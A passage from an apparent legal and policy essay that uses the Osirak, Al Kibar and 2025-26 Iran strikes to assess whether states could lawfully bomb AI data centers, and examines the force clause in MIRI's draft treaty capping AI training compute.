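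Israel also had a stronger case for self-defense than most attackers of a data center would have. Iraq was a declared enemy, its leader had spoken publicly of an atomic weapon, and nobody doubted what such a weapon could do. If a strike in those circumstances was not self-defense, a strike on a company's half-built cluster is unlikely to be. The words "or threats thereof" would also be a problem for a declared red line, since the Council objected to Israel threatening another raid as well as to its carrying one out.

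Lawyers who defend preventive strikes read the vote more narrowly. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador to the UN, said Washington thought Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. That reasoning does not rule out a strike after diplomacy has failed. The Council also noted in the preamble that Iraq had joined the NPT and that the IAEA had found its safeguards "satisfactorily applied to date", while Israel had never joined. On this reading, the Council was protecting a reactor under inspection and did not decide what states may do about a hidden one.

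Defenders of preventive strikes also cite later American and Israeli practice, chiefly the Bush administration's 2002 strategy and the last-chance argument for bombing Iran in 2025. Reiter records that Dick Cheney, defense secretary in 1991, personally thanked the Osirak pilots for making the American job easier in the Gulf War. But the United States had voted to condemn the Osirak raid, and a government can welcome a raid it considers unlawful. Two or three governments also can't change the Charter for its other members. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that conduct that departs from a rule is normally a breach of it, and can be evidence of a new rule only if other states share the view that the law has changed.

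The argument about inspections seems stronger than the one about later practice because it relies on facts that the Council itself mentioned. It would help a coalition only against an AI project that was secret or refused inspectors. A builder that had opened its data center to inspection would be in Iraq's position in 1981, even if the attackers thought it was fooling the inspectors.

### Did the raid work?

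Many people who concede that the raid was illegal still think it succeeded. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it had delayed Iraq by as much as fifteen years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the raid only set the program back, but that the delay kept Iraq from having a bomb when it fought the United States in 1991, after which sanctions and inspections ended the program for good. If he is right, a strike can succeed just by delaying a program, provided that something else then ends it.

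Reiter doubts that the raid bought much time. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Within months of the raid Saddam brought him back to the program, told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and made a secret weapon the goal. Reiter gives these figures for the program's growth:

| | Scientists | Money |
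|---|---|---|
| Before the raid | 400 | $400 million |
| After the raid | 7,000 | $10 billion |

Reiter takes these figures from Jafar's memoir and from a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi physicist, whose reliability is disputed. A former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza came to think that he exaggerated. Reiter does not specify which years the sums cover, and Iraq's long war with Iran may account for some of the growth. But the increase itself is fairly clear. A third scientist, Imad Khadduri, remembered going "full speed ahead" after the attack with unlimited resources.

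Iraq also hid its program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq's scientists worked elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings, and to fit walls that would blow outward in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can create a false sense of security in this way.

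Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter calls the raid's most able defender, makes the best argument for it. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and Tamsett thinks the difficulty of enrichment explains why Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate of the reactor's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is far above other estimates, and that France would have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried to make plutonium. He also points out that in 1991 Iraq had still not mastered the explosive lenses and other parts that either kind of bomb requires. On his account, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid. By 1990 Jafar expected to have working centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in 1993 or 1994, and no inspector knew about them.

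Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of both arguments. She found that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, as Tamsett says. But the raid also triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, and ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. She concludes that preventive attacks can increase the long-term danger from the country attacked.

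Braut-Hegghammer's account differs from Reiter's on what the Israeli raid interrupted. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his source is Hamza's memoir. If the order was real, the raid enlarged and redirected an existing effort. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid provoked the program Israel had wanted to prevent. Either way, Iraq's program was larger in 1990 than in 1981, and inspectors couldn't see it.

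Iraq's nuclear weapons program ended because of its defeat in 1991, after it invaded Kuwait, and the intrusive inspections that followed. Israel could not have counted on either when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. A coalition that bombed a data center to gain time would therefore need its own plan for using that time. Bombing an inspected data center would also give other builders less reason to let inspectors into theirs.

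### Al Kibar

Syria never told the IAEA about its reactor. It stood near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, and US intelligence later concluded that North Korea had helped build it (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Syria had added walls and roof sections to hide the building's shape, and American analysts who noticed it in satellite pictures could not tell what it was for. By most published accounts, Israel found out about the reactor early in 2007, when its agents copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian nuclear official's computer in Europe. Israeli officials took the pictures to Washington that April.

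Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. US intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalled telling Olmert that he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies were prepared to call it a weapons program. Bush proposed to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it. Cheney, by then vice president, argued for bombing, but by his own account nobody else in the room agreed with him.

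American agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons four years earlier, which probably influenced the decision. Even so, Bush, who had made the broadest modern claim to preventive force, declined to use it when he had evidence of the building but not of its purpose. Evidence about an AI project could easily have the same gap. A government might know that a huge training run was under way but not what the builder intended to do with the model.

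Israel destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007, but did not announce the strike. Syria reported only that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions. Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, later said the strike had hit an unused military building. By the end of October, Syria had leveled the site. In June 2008, IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium there. Syria said the particles came from Israel's missiles.

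The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) rejects this explanation as improbable. The river pumps at the site had enough capacity to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, far more than a missile depot needs, and Syria rerouted the pipes after the bombing. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June 2011 its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement. The finding went to the Security Council (UN, 2011), which took no action against Syria.

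Proof came only after rebels overthrew Assad in late 2024. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of September 1, 2026, which confirmed that the building was a reactor under construction. Inspectors also found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. Murphy reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a week later that the reactor had been nearly complete and was of a type that could quickly make material for weapons. Grossi did not go so far as to say that the program clearly had a military purpose, according to *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026), from the Greek outlet Newsbeast.

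Israel was therefore right that the building was a reactor. The new evidence is less complete on the question that had troubled Bush. The IAEA listed the reactor, a fuel factory and a fuel store as undeclared facilities, but no plant for separating plutonium. Establishing this much took nineteen years and a change of government, even though the attack had left walls, pipes and uranium dust at the site. Inspectors would learn much less from the remains of a bombed data center about the model being trained there.

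As a way of stopping a program, Al Kibar looks better than Osirak. Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor, and kept its uranium hidden. Defenders of the strike add that the Islamic State overran most of the province in 2014 and might have captured a working reactor. (Israel could not have known that in 2007, and Syria's dependence on North Korean help and its civil war may explain much of the failure to rebuild.)

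### Why almost nobody protested

Israeli officials thought Assad would be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Military censors barred Israeli journalists from reporting the strike unless they attributed the news to foreign sources, and the government did not acknowledge it until March 2018. The Bush administration also kept quiet until April 2008, when it published its evidence. American officials said they had waited partly to avoid pushing Syria into a war.

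The arrangement worked because Assad had his own reason to cooperate. He could not protest the loss of a reactor without admitting that he had built one in breach of the NPT. By denying that Israel had hit anything important, he gave up his strongest complaint but avoided having to retaliate. Syria complained to the UN about the violation of its airspace but did not press the Security Council to condemn the bombing.

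Other governments then had little to respond to, because Israel had not claimed the strike, Syria denied that there had been a reactor, and nobody put a resolution to a vote. Arab governments that did not want a nuclear-armed Syria could avoid both endorsing an Israeli raid and defending Assad. North Korea did condemn the strike. Iran's delegation told the IAEA's board in September 2026 that it had condemned Israel's attacks on Syria for more than a decade (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). The IAEA wrote in 2011 that it regretted that force was used before it had been given a chance to establish the facts, and that nobody had shared the intelligence with it in time.

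### Does silence count as acceptance?

The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

A supporter of preventive strikes could argue that Al Kibar met these conditions from April 2008. The facts were public by then, and governments that had condemned the raid on Osirak within twelve days did not condemn this one. They mostly stayed silent again in 2018, when Israel took credit for it. Combined with the narrow reading of Resolution 487, their silence suggests a rule that a state may bomb a secret reactor but not an inspected one.

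Israel offered no legal argument for its 2007 strike on Al Kibar, so other states had none to accept. It also didn't send the Security Council the report that Article 51 requires. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated the lack of a report as a sign that a state may not have believed its own claim of self-defense. One raid also does little to establish a practice, and the governments that kept quiet had reasons unrelated to law, such as dislike of Assad and fear of a regional war. Al Kibar shows that states will sometimes let a preventive strike pass. It is much weaker evidence of what they think the law permits than the fifteen votes for the resolution that called Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor a clear violation.

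### Could a strike on a data center stay quiet?

If a strike destroyed a data center that served the public, the owner's government could hardly claim, as Assad did, that the building had been empty. In October 2025 a technical fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, Signal and several British banks, and users all over the world noticed within minutes. Amazon fixed that fault within a day, but nobody could repair a bombed building that quickly. Some services would switch to computers elsewhere, but the owner would still have to explain the loss to its customers, its insurers and probably its shareholders.

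The loss of a remote cluster used only for training would be easier to keep quiet, because no outside customers would notice it. A government that had built the cluster secretly in breach of a treaty would have much the same motive as Assad to deny the loss, and could blame an electrical fire. It would still have to silence the staff and hide the damage from satellites. Independent researchers identified the Syrian site in commercial satellite images within about seven weeks of the strike, and such images are far easier to get now.

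The attackers would also have to want to keep quiet about the strike. Israel wanted to destroy one reactor without starting a war, so it had no need to explain itself to anyone else. A coalition enforcing limits on AI would want other builders to know what had happened to the data center and why. Once it told them, the government of the country it had bombed would face pressure to retaliate, and every other government would have to decide whether to call the strike illegal.

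## What did the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026 show?

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. The 2025 strikes wrecked Iran's working enrichment plants. They also ended inspections there, and no inspector has since been able to check what happened to the uranium. Several Western leaders defended the 2025 strikes, but American allies were much less willing to help in 2026.

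### From a finding to a war

Unlike Syria, Iran ran most of its nuclear program openly. It belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its plants at Natanz and Fordow, where centrifuges enriched uranium by raising its proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Weapons use about 90 percent, and a 2015 agreement, which had since collapsed, limited Iran to 3.67 percent. Western governments saw no civilian reason for enriching to 60 percent. But the IAEA said it had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons program, as Israel National News (2025) reported in *IAEA: Iran blocking inspections of bombed nuclear sites*.

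On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites, according to a November 2026 IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel started bombing that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

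The United States joined in on June 22. Its bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on June 24 and lasted eight months. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva in February 2026, but their third round of talks that year ended on February 26 without a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, this time targeting Iran's leaders and missiles as well as its nuclear program.

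The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Iran retaliated against American forces and against Gulf states that had not joined the war. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. By the end of March, D'Alessandra counted at least thirteen American service members killed and nearly 2,000 deaths across the region.

The war has not properly ended. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June that soon broke down in a dispute over the strait. The memorandum had given the two sides sixty days to reach a final peace. Xinhua's *As 60-day deadline for peace deal expires, US, Iran further apart over way forward* (2026) reports that they were further apart than before when the deadline passed in August.

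The US Navy now blockades Iran's ports. In November the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, citing NBC News, reported that American and Iranian forces were still exchanging limited strikes almost daily and announcing few of them. According to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), President Trump said on December 1 that the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to force an end to the blockade.

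### What Israel and the United States told the Security Council

Both governments relied mainly on the claim that they were already at war with Iran, and neither asked the Council to accept a general right of preventive strike. If they were already at war, they did not need to show that a new attack was imminent, because their right of self-defense already applied, and only the laws of war limited what they could hit.

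Israel made this argument in a letter of August 17, 2025. The United States referred to an ongoing armed conflict in its letter of June 2025 and again on March 10, 2026, and also said it was acting in collective self-defense of Israel. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the Council in February that Iran's conduct amounted to "ongoing attacks" and was part of a long pattern of aggression.

D'Alessandra rejects the American version on the facts. Whether an armed conflict exists depends on whether there is fighting, and the United States and Iran were not fighting just before February 28. The Israeli version is stronger, given Iran's support for Hamas and Hezbollah. But she quotes two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who thought the ceasefires of 2024 and 2025 had made it much harder to describe Iran as still engaged in an armed attack.

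The other argument was that waiting would lose the last chance to stop an Iranian bomb. Shany and Cohen had treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as an important factor in judging Israel's 2025 campaign. They found the claim of imminence less persuasive in 2026 because, by all accounts, the earlier strikes had set the program back. Anyone enforcing limits on AI would repeatedly face this difficulty. A builder can buy new chips, so a coalition might have to bomb the builder's data centers every few years, and each successful raid would weaken the claim that the next one was the last chance.

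Some of the American justifications changed from week to week. Trump warned of missiles that could "soon" reach the United States, but his director of national intelligence testified in March that Iran could begin to develop such a missile before 2035 if it chose to. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said on March 2 that the United States had acted first because Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then have struck American forces. He later took this back. Eliav Lieblich, another lawyer quoted by D'Alessandra, replied that a state cannot claim to be preventing retaliation for an attack it is helping to carry out. A government that supplied intelligence for an ally's raid on a data center, then joined in because it expected reprisals, would face the same objection.

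D'Alessandra concludes that, on the evidence made public so far, the 2026 attack was unlawful. Experts had disagreed about whether the 2025 strikes were legal, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls them illegal.

### Did governments become more tolerant?

Israel had more open support in June 2025 than after the raid on Osirak, which the United States and Britain voted to condemn. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for "all of us". After the American strikes, Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said he would not agree that they broke international law. Australia's government backed the strikes.

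Other governments, including some close American allies, disagreed. Japan had condemned Israel's first strikes before it joined the G7 statement. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb but said the American strikes had no legal basis. A group of about twenty Arab and Muslim-majority countries condemned Israel's attack. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include Iran, China, India and Brazil, called the strikes on Iran a violation of international law but did not name the countries responsible.

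The Security Council never condemned the strikes, but that is little evidence of what its members thought, because the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution. It had been free to vote against Israel in 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. If the Council's silence counted as acceptance, any permanent member could make its own wars lawful by vetoing resolutions against them.

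The 2026 campaign is a better test of whether tolerance was growing, because governments had to decide whether to help. Many American allies refused to let US forces launch attacks from bases on their territory, and Britain at first withheld the base on Diego Garcia. Several major NATO members refused to join naval operations to reopen the strait. By the end of March, twenty-two countries had agreed only to escort tankers after the fighting stopped, or to allow the use of their bases for defense against Iran's retaliation. D'Alessandra attributes this partly to legal caution, since a state that assists aggression may itself be responsible for it. (They may also have been afraid of Iranian missiles.)

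She also reports that some allies sympathized with the complaint that international law offers no adequate answer to a threat like Iran, although they later called the campaign inconsistent with that law. It seems premature to read the muted criticism as a sign that a right of self-preservation is gaining ground, as some scholars think it might be. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming to fall within an exception to it. Israel and the United States claimed such an exception when they said they were acting in self-defense in an existing war.

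A few Western governments have become more willing to defend a strike on a nuclear program, at least when the target is Iran and the fighting is short. Their support is weak grounds for a legal rule that would also cover data centers. Iran had spent decades arming groups that attacked Israel and had enriched uranium well beyond any civilian need, and a company training a large model would have done nothing comparable.

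### Months or years?

Trump said on the night of the American strikes that they had obliterated Iran's main enrichment plants. Two days later, journalists obtained a preliminary assessment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated that the strikes had set the program back only a few months. On June 25, John Ratcliffe, the head of the CIA, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Grossi, the IAEA's head, said a few days later that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. On July 2, the Pentagon publicly estimated the setback at one to two years.

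These estimates partly measured different things. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding large plants, while Grossi was talking about getting a few groups of centrifuges running, which takes much less space and equipment. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission came closest to combining the two when it estimated on June 25 that the strikes had set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by many years. It added that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material.

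The longer estimates have held up fairly well for the plants. The 2025 strikes destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and badly damaged the other two, the Greek outlet Liberal.gr reported in November 2025. In October 2026, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the facilities hit in either year, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The second war probably explains some of the apparent lack of rebuilding, and satellites cannot show what Iran may be building underground.

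Nobody has established what happened to the nuclear material. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contained up to about 265 kilograms of that isotope, hence the common figure of ten weapons. Reaching 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working warhead.

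The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of the stock remain at one site. Diplomats quoted in 2025 thought that much of the stock was in deep tunnels at Isfahan, where the bombs had hit the entrances but apparently did limited damage inside. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Western officials were citing intelligence that a significant portion was probably under Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. These accounts may describe different parts of the stock, or Iran may have moved it. The same article quoted a European official who said the campaign had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it", but he spoke anonymously and relied on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

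### The inspectors' finding and the end of inspections

The board's finding of June 12, 2025, did not authorize anyone to use force. The board did not refer the matter to the Security Council until a second resolution, on September 9, 2026, which passed 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstaining. After the board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions, but never authorized an attack. Further Council action is unlikely this time, since Russia and China say the referral has no legal basis.

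The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran when the bombing started and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025. In early July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. Between June 2025 and the second war, Iran let inspectors into nearly all of the undamaged facilities at least once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). No inspector has entered the enrichment plants bombed in June 2025. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) mentions only one recent visit, to the Bushehr power station in September 2026.

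Inspectors should normally check uranium enriched to this level every month. The IAEA has been unable to track it for about eighteen months, so it says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared material in peaceful use. The agency has not accused Iran of building a bomb, but without more evidence, neither Iran nor its enemies can show whether Iran is complying.

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry in September blamed any supposed non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the IAEA board's original finding, which came before them, but they are a much better explanation of why inspectors lost access afterwards. Iranian officials cite safety and say inspectors may return to the damaged sites only once the war is permanently over. They have another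 obvious reason to refuse, since an accurate report of what survived would help the United States choose its next targets.

Defenders of the strikes can answer that inspections were not solving the problem. Inspectors had watched Iran accumulate the 60 percent uranium, and had spent years asking about traces at undeclared sites without getting a satisfactory explanation. Without the strikes, Iran would probably have had three working plants in 2026 and more uranium. This is a reasonable argument for destroying the plants, but a weaker one that the strikes solved the problem, because the attackers can no longer see most of the smaller program that remains.

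Iran may also leave the NPT. Its parliament took up a fast-track bill to do so after the September referral (Al-Sharif, 2026, *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course*).

An AI treaty with its own inspectors would have to address this problem from the start. If builders expected to be bombed the day after a finding of non-compliance, they would have good reason to expel the inspectors before the finding. Governments on the treaty's board might also hesitate to vote for an accurate finding if they thought another state would use it as a pretext for an attack. A treaty could reduce the danger by specifying what follows a finding, such as a deadline to comply and then sanctions. However, Iran's case suggests that a state determined to strike may not wait for the procedure to finish.

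### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Model weights are roughly comparable to Iran's uranium. Bombing an enrichment plant or a data center does not establish where its product is, and copied weights are far easier to hide than uranium. A strike late in a training run could therefore create the same uncertainty about the weights that remains about Iran's uranium.

The IAEA could measure how close Iran was to having enough material for a weapon. Inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had and how enriched it was, and governments broadly agreed on what those numbers meant. A treaty could cap the compute used in a training run, but there is no accepted amount of compute at which a model becomes able to kill people. The Security Council would therefore learn much less about the danger from a finding that a developer had exceeded the cap than it did from the IAEA's figures.

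The American bombers' success over Fordow in June 2025 is almost no evidence that anyone could do the same to a data center in the United States or China, where the leading AI projects are. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Israel had already destroyed much of its air defense when the bombers arrived. The United States and China have nuclear weapons and far stronger defenses. The Fordow strike is more relevant to a cluster in a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful protector.

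Even against Iran, the attackers' superiority was not decisive. The war had cost the United States $48.3 billion by late November, according to Al-Sharif. Iran had also attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reports that Trump held off further large-scale bombing partly because he feared Iranian reprisals against Gulf energy infrastructure, and that he had come to believe more bombing would not change the outcome.

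## Can a treaty authorize force against its own parties in advance?

Iran never agreed that other states could bomb its nuclear plants if it broke the NPT, so Israel and the United States had to justify their strikes as self-defense. An AI treaty could try to avoid that difficulty by having each party consent to force in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether such a clause would be valid. It would probably not protect the attackers if the target government had withdrawn its consent, and it could not authorize force against a state that never joined.

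### MIRI's "Protective Actions"

MIRI's draft treaty contains a clause of this kind. An early version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It warned that its drafters were "not well-versed in international law". In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a longer version for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

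Both versions ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The cap is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to start. The draft presumes that any unauthorized work above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a company could trigger the article by training an oversized model meant only for customer service. The draft also uses imminence more loosely than the law of self-defense does, because forbidden computing only has to be about to start.

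The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures, and military strikes to disable or destroy AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate, and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other approaches, "such as" sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, or an appeal to the Security Council. Since these are only examples, a party could apparently comply without going to the Council.

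The draft forbids parties from using an action as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory or resources. The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and not to treat a measured action as aggression or as a justification for using force.

Any single party may decide to act. The treaty's Executive Council can recommend an action, but its approval is not required, and it reviews the action only afterwards. The wording of Article XII hardly changed between the book's version and the report, or in the report's later revision. The composition of the Executive Council changed much more:

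| | Version with the book | MIRI report |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Most decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Who may start a protective action | Any party | Any party |
| Who hears the result of the review | All the parties | Not specified |

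Under the later version, the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own strike was unjustified, and could certainly block an inspection of its own data centers. A smaller party would have neither power, and would in effect be consenting to let either country decide whether to bomb it.

Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave the use of force unmentioned, as many arms control treaties do. They prefer an explicit clause because they think a clear threat will deter more and a written rule can limit abuse. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts from the same cap of 10^24 but has no clause on force. Parties would report suspected violators to the Security Council and settle their own disputes peacefully. This is plainly lawful, but a permanent member could veto Council action.

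Article XII begins by invoking the right of self-defense and asserts that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action, but declaring this in a treaty does not turn a training run into an armed attack. The article also "authorizes" force. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 says both that the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out narrow operations and that it authorizes them. States hardly need a treaty to acknowledge a right they already have, but if they lack it, only the parties' consent can supply it.

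### The case for consent

Governments often allow foreign forces to fight on their territory. *Intervention by Invitation* cites a 1976 Security Council resolution recalling the "inherent and lawful right of every State" to request assistance from others.

Some lawyers treat consent as an excuse for something that would otherwise be a breach. On that view, MIRI's clause would fail if the whole ban on force is a peremptory norm, because nothing can excuse breaching such a norm. Other lawyers think that a state using force with a government's permission isn't using force against that government's country, so there is nothing to excuse. The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility gives this second view some support, since it accepts that a state may validly consent to a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose.

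However, unlike a government that invites foreign aircraft to bomb rebels, a government whose own data center is the target usually doesn't want the strike to succeed. MIRI's clause therefore has to keep a government's consent in effect even after that government has changed its mind.

David Wippman, an American international lawyer, defended some treaties that authorize force against their own parties in advance in *Treaty-Based Intervention* (1995). He argued that a state can exercise its sovereignty by agreeing to limits on it, and that a treaty may sometimes authorize an intervention that the government in power opposes. He focused largely on divided societies, where a treaty may protect one community from a government that the other controls. In *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention*, Hathaway, Brower and colleagues (2013) also drew on advance consent, as a way for states to arrange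 outside help against future atrocities.

The same argument is somewhat persuasive for AI. The United States might give up its large training runs only if it were sure that China could not resume its own, and China would want the same assurance. An advance commitment is useful because it binds a later government that regrets it. If either country could cancel its consent after an attack was launched, the clause would not reassure either of them.

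### Why the clause might fail

Olivier Corten, a Belgian scholar who reads the ban on force strictly, rejects a standing treaty right to intervene. He argues in *The Law Against War* that a government must consent to the particular operation. The Institut de droit international (2011), a private body of leading international lawyers, took the same position in a resolution on military assistance. Under the resolution, a government that has agreed to such help by treaty must still make a separate request each time.

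The resolution is not binding, and it concerns troops sent to help a government rather than to attack its facilities. But if foreign states must ask a government again before sending troops to help it, it seems odd that they could bomb its facilities without asking again.

Congo let Ugandan troops operate in its eastern provinces and then told them to leave. In a case Congo brought against Uganda, the International Court of Justice held in 2005 that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time, without any formality. Supporters of a force clause can point out that the Court traced Congo's consent to an earlier, informal arrangement, not to the treaty the two countries had signed. The Court therefore did not decide whether a state can give up its right to withdraw consent.

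If a treaty can bind a party to its advance consent to force, a party that withdrew that consent would breach the treaty. The others could then suspend their own obligations or take peaceful countermeasures, but the breach would not obviously entitle them to launch an airstrike.

MIRI's clause could also endanger the rest of the treaty. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it, and Article 44 does not allow a court to remove only the offending clause. If MIRI's clause conflicted with the ban on force in this way, the compute cap and the inspections would be void as well. A prudent drafter would put the clause in a separate protocol.

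The UN Charter has a milder rule for conflicts with other treaties. Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other agreement. The AI treaty would remain valid, but the promises in Article XII would have no effect wherever they required something the Charter forbids. A court would probably try to avoid the conflict by reading Article XII to allow only force that the Charter already permits. The treaty would still be valid on that reading, but its force clause would add nothing to the right of self-defense or the powers of the Security Council.

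Calling the coalition a regional organization would not remove the need for Security Council authorization. Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional bodies to take enforcement action without it, and a pact led by the United States and China is hardly regional. Its members might answer that action the target has consented to is not enforcement, but that depends on whether the target still consents.

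### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a treaty with automatic punishment in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, wanted an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. He told the commission that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The permanent members of the Security Council would have kept their veto on other matters.

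The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and destroyed first, and refused to give up the veto. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect. Seventy years later, in writing about nuclear disarmament, Koplow (2016) was still looking for a way around the "nyet power" of the five permanent members.

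Baruch's approach was legally more conventional than MIRI's, because the Security Council would have decided on punishment and no single government could have bombed a violator on its own judgment. The obstacle was the veto, which is part of the UN Charter and cannot be changed unless all five permanent members ratify the amendment. The five could promise by treaty not to use the veto in certain cases, but a veto that broke the promise would still be valid.

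The commission's report also noted that a violation might be so grave as to give rise to the right of self-defense under Article 51, which helps MIRI's case. A year after the Charter was signed, ten governments were willing to say that breaking an arms control treaty could sometimes trigger that right. However, they were discussing atomic bombs soon after Hiroshima, and they did not specify what kind of violation would be enough.

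### Cyprus, the African Union and ECOWAS

Cyprus shows what can happen when a state relies on such a clause. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution in a 1960 treaty. If somebody breached it, the three were to consult. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to "take action" solely to restore the arrangements the treaty had created. The text did not mention force, and Cyprus argued in the 1960s that the treaty could not authorize it under the Charter.

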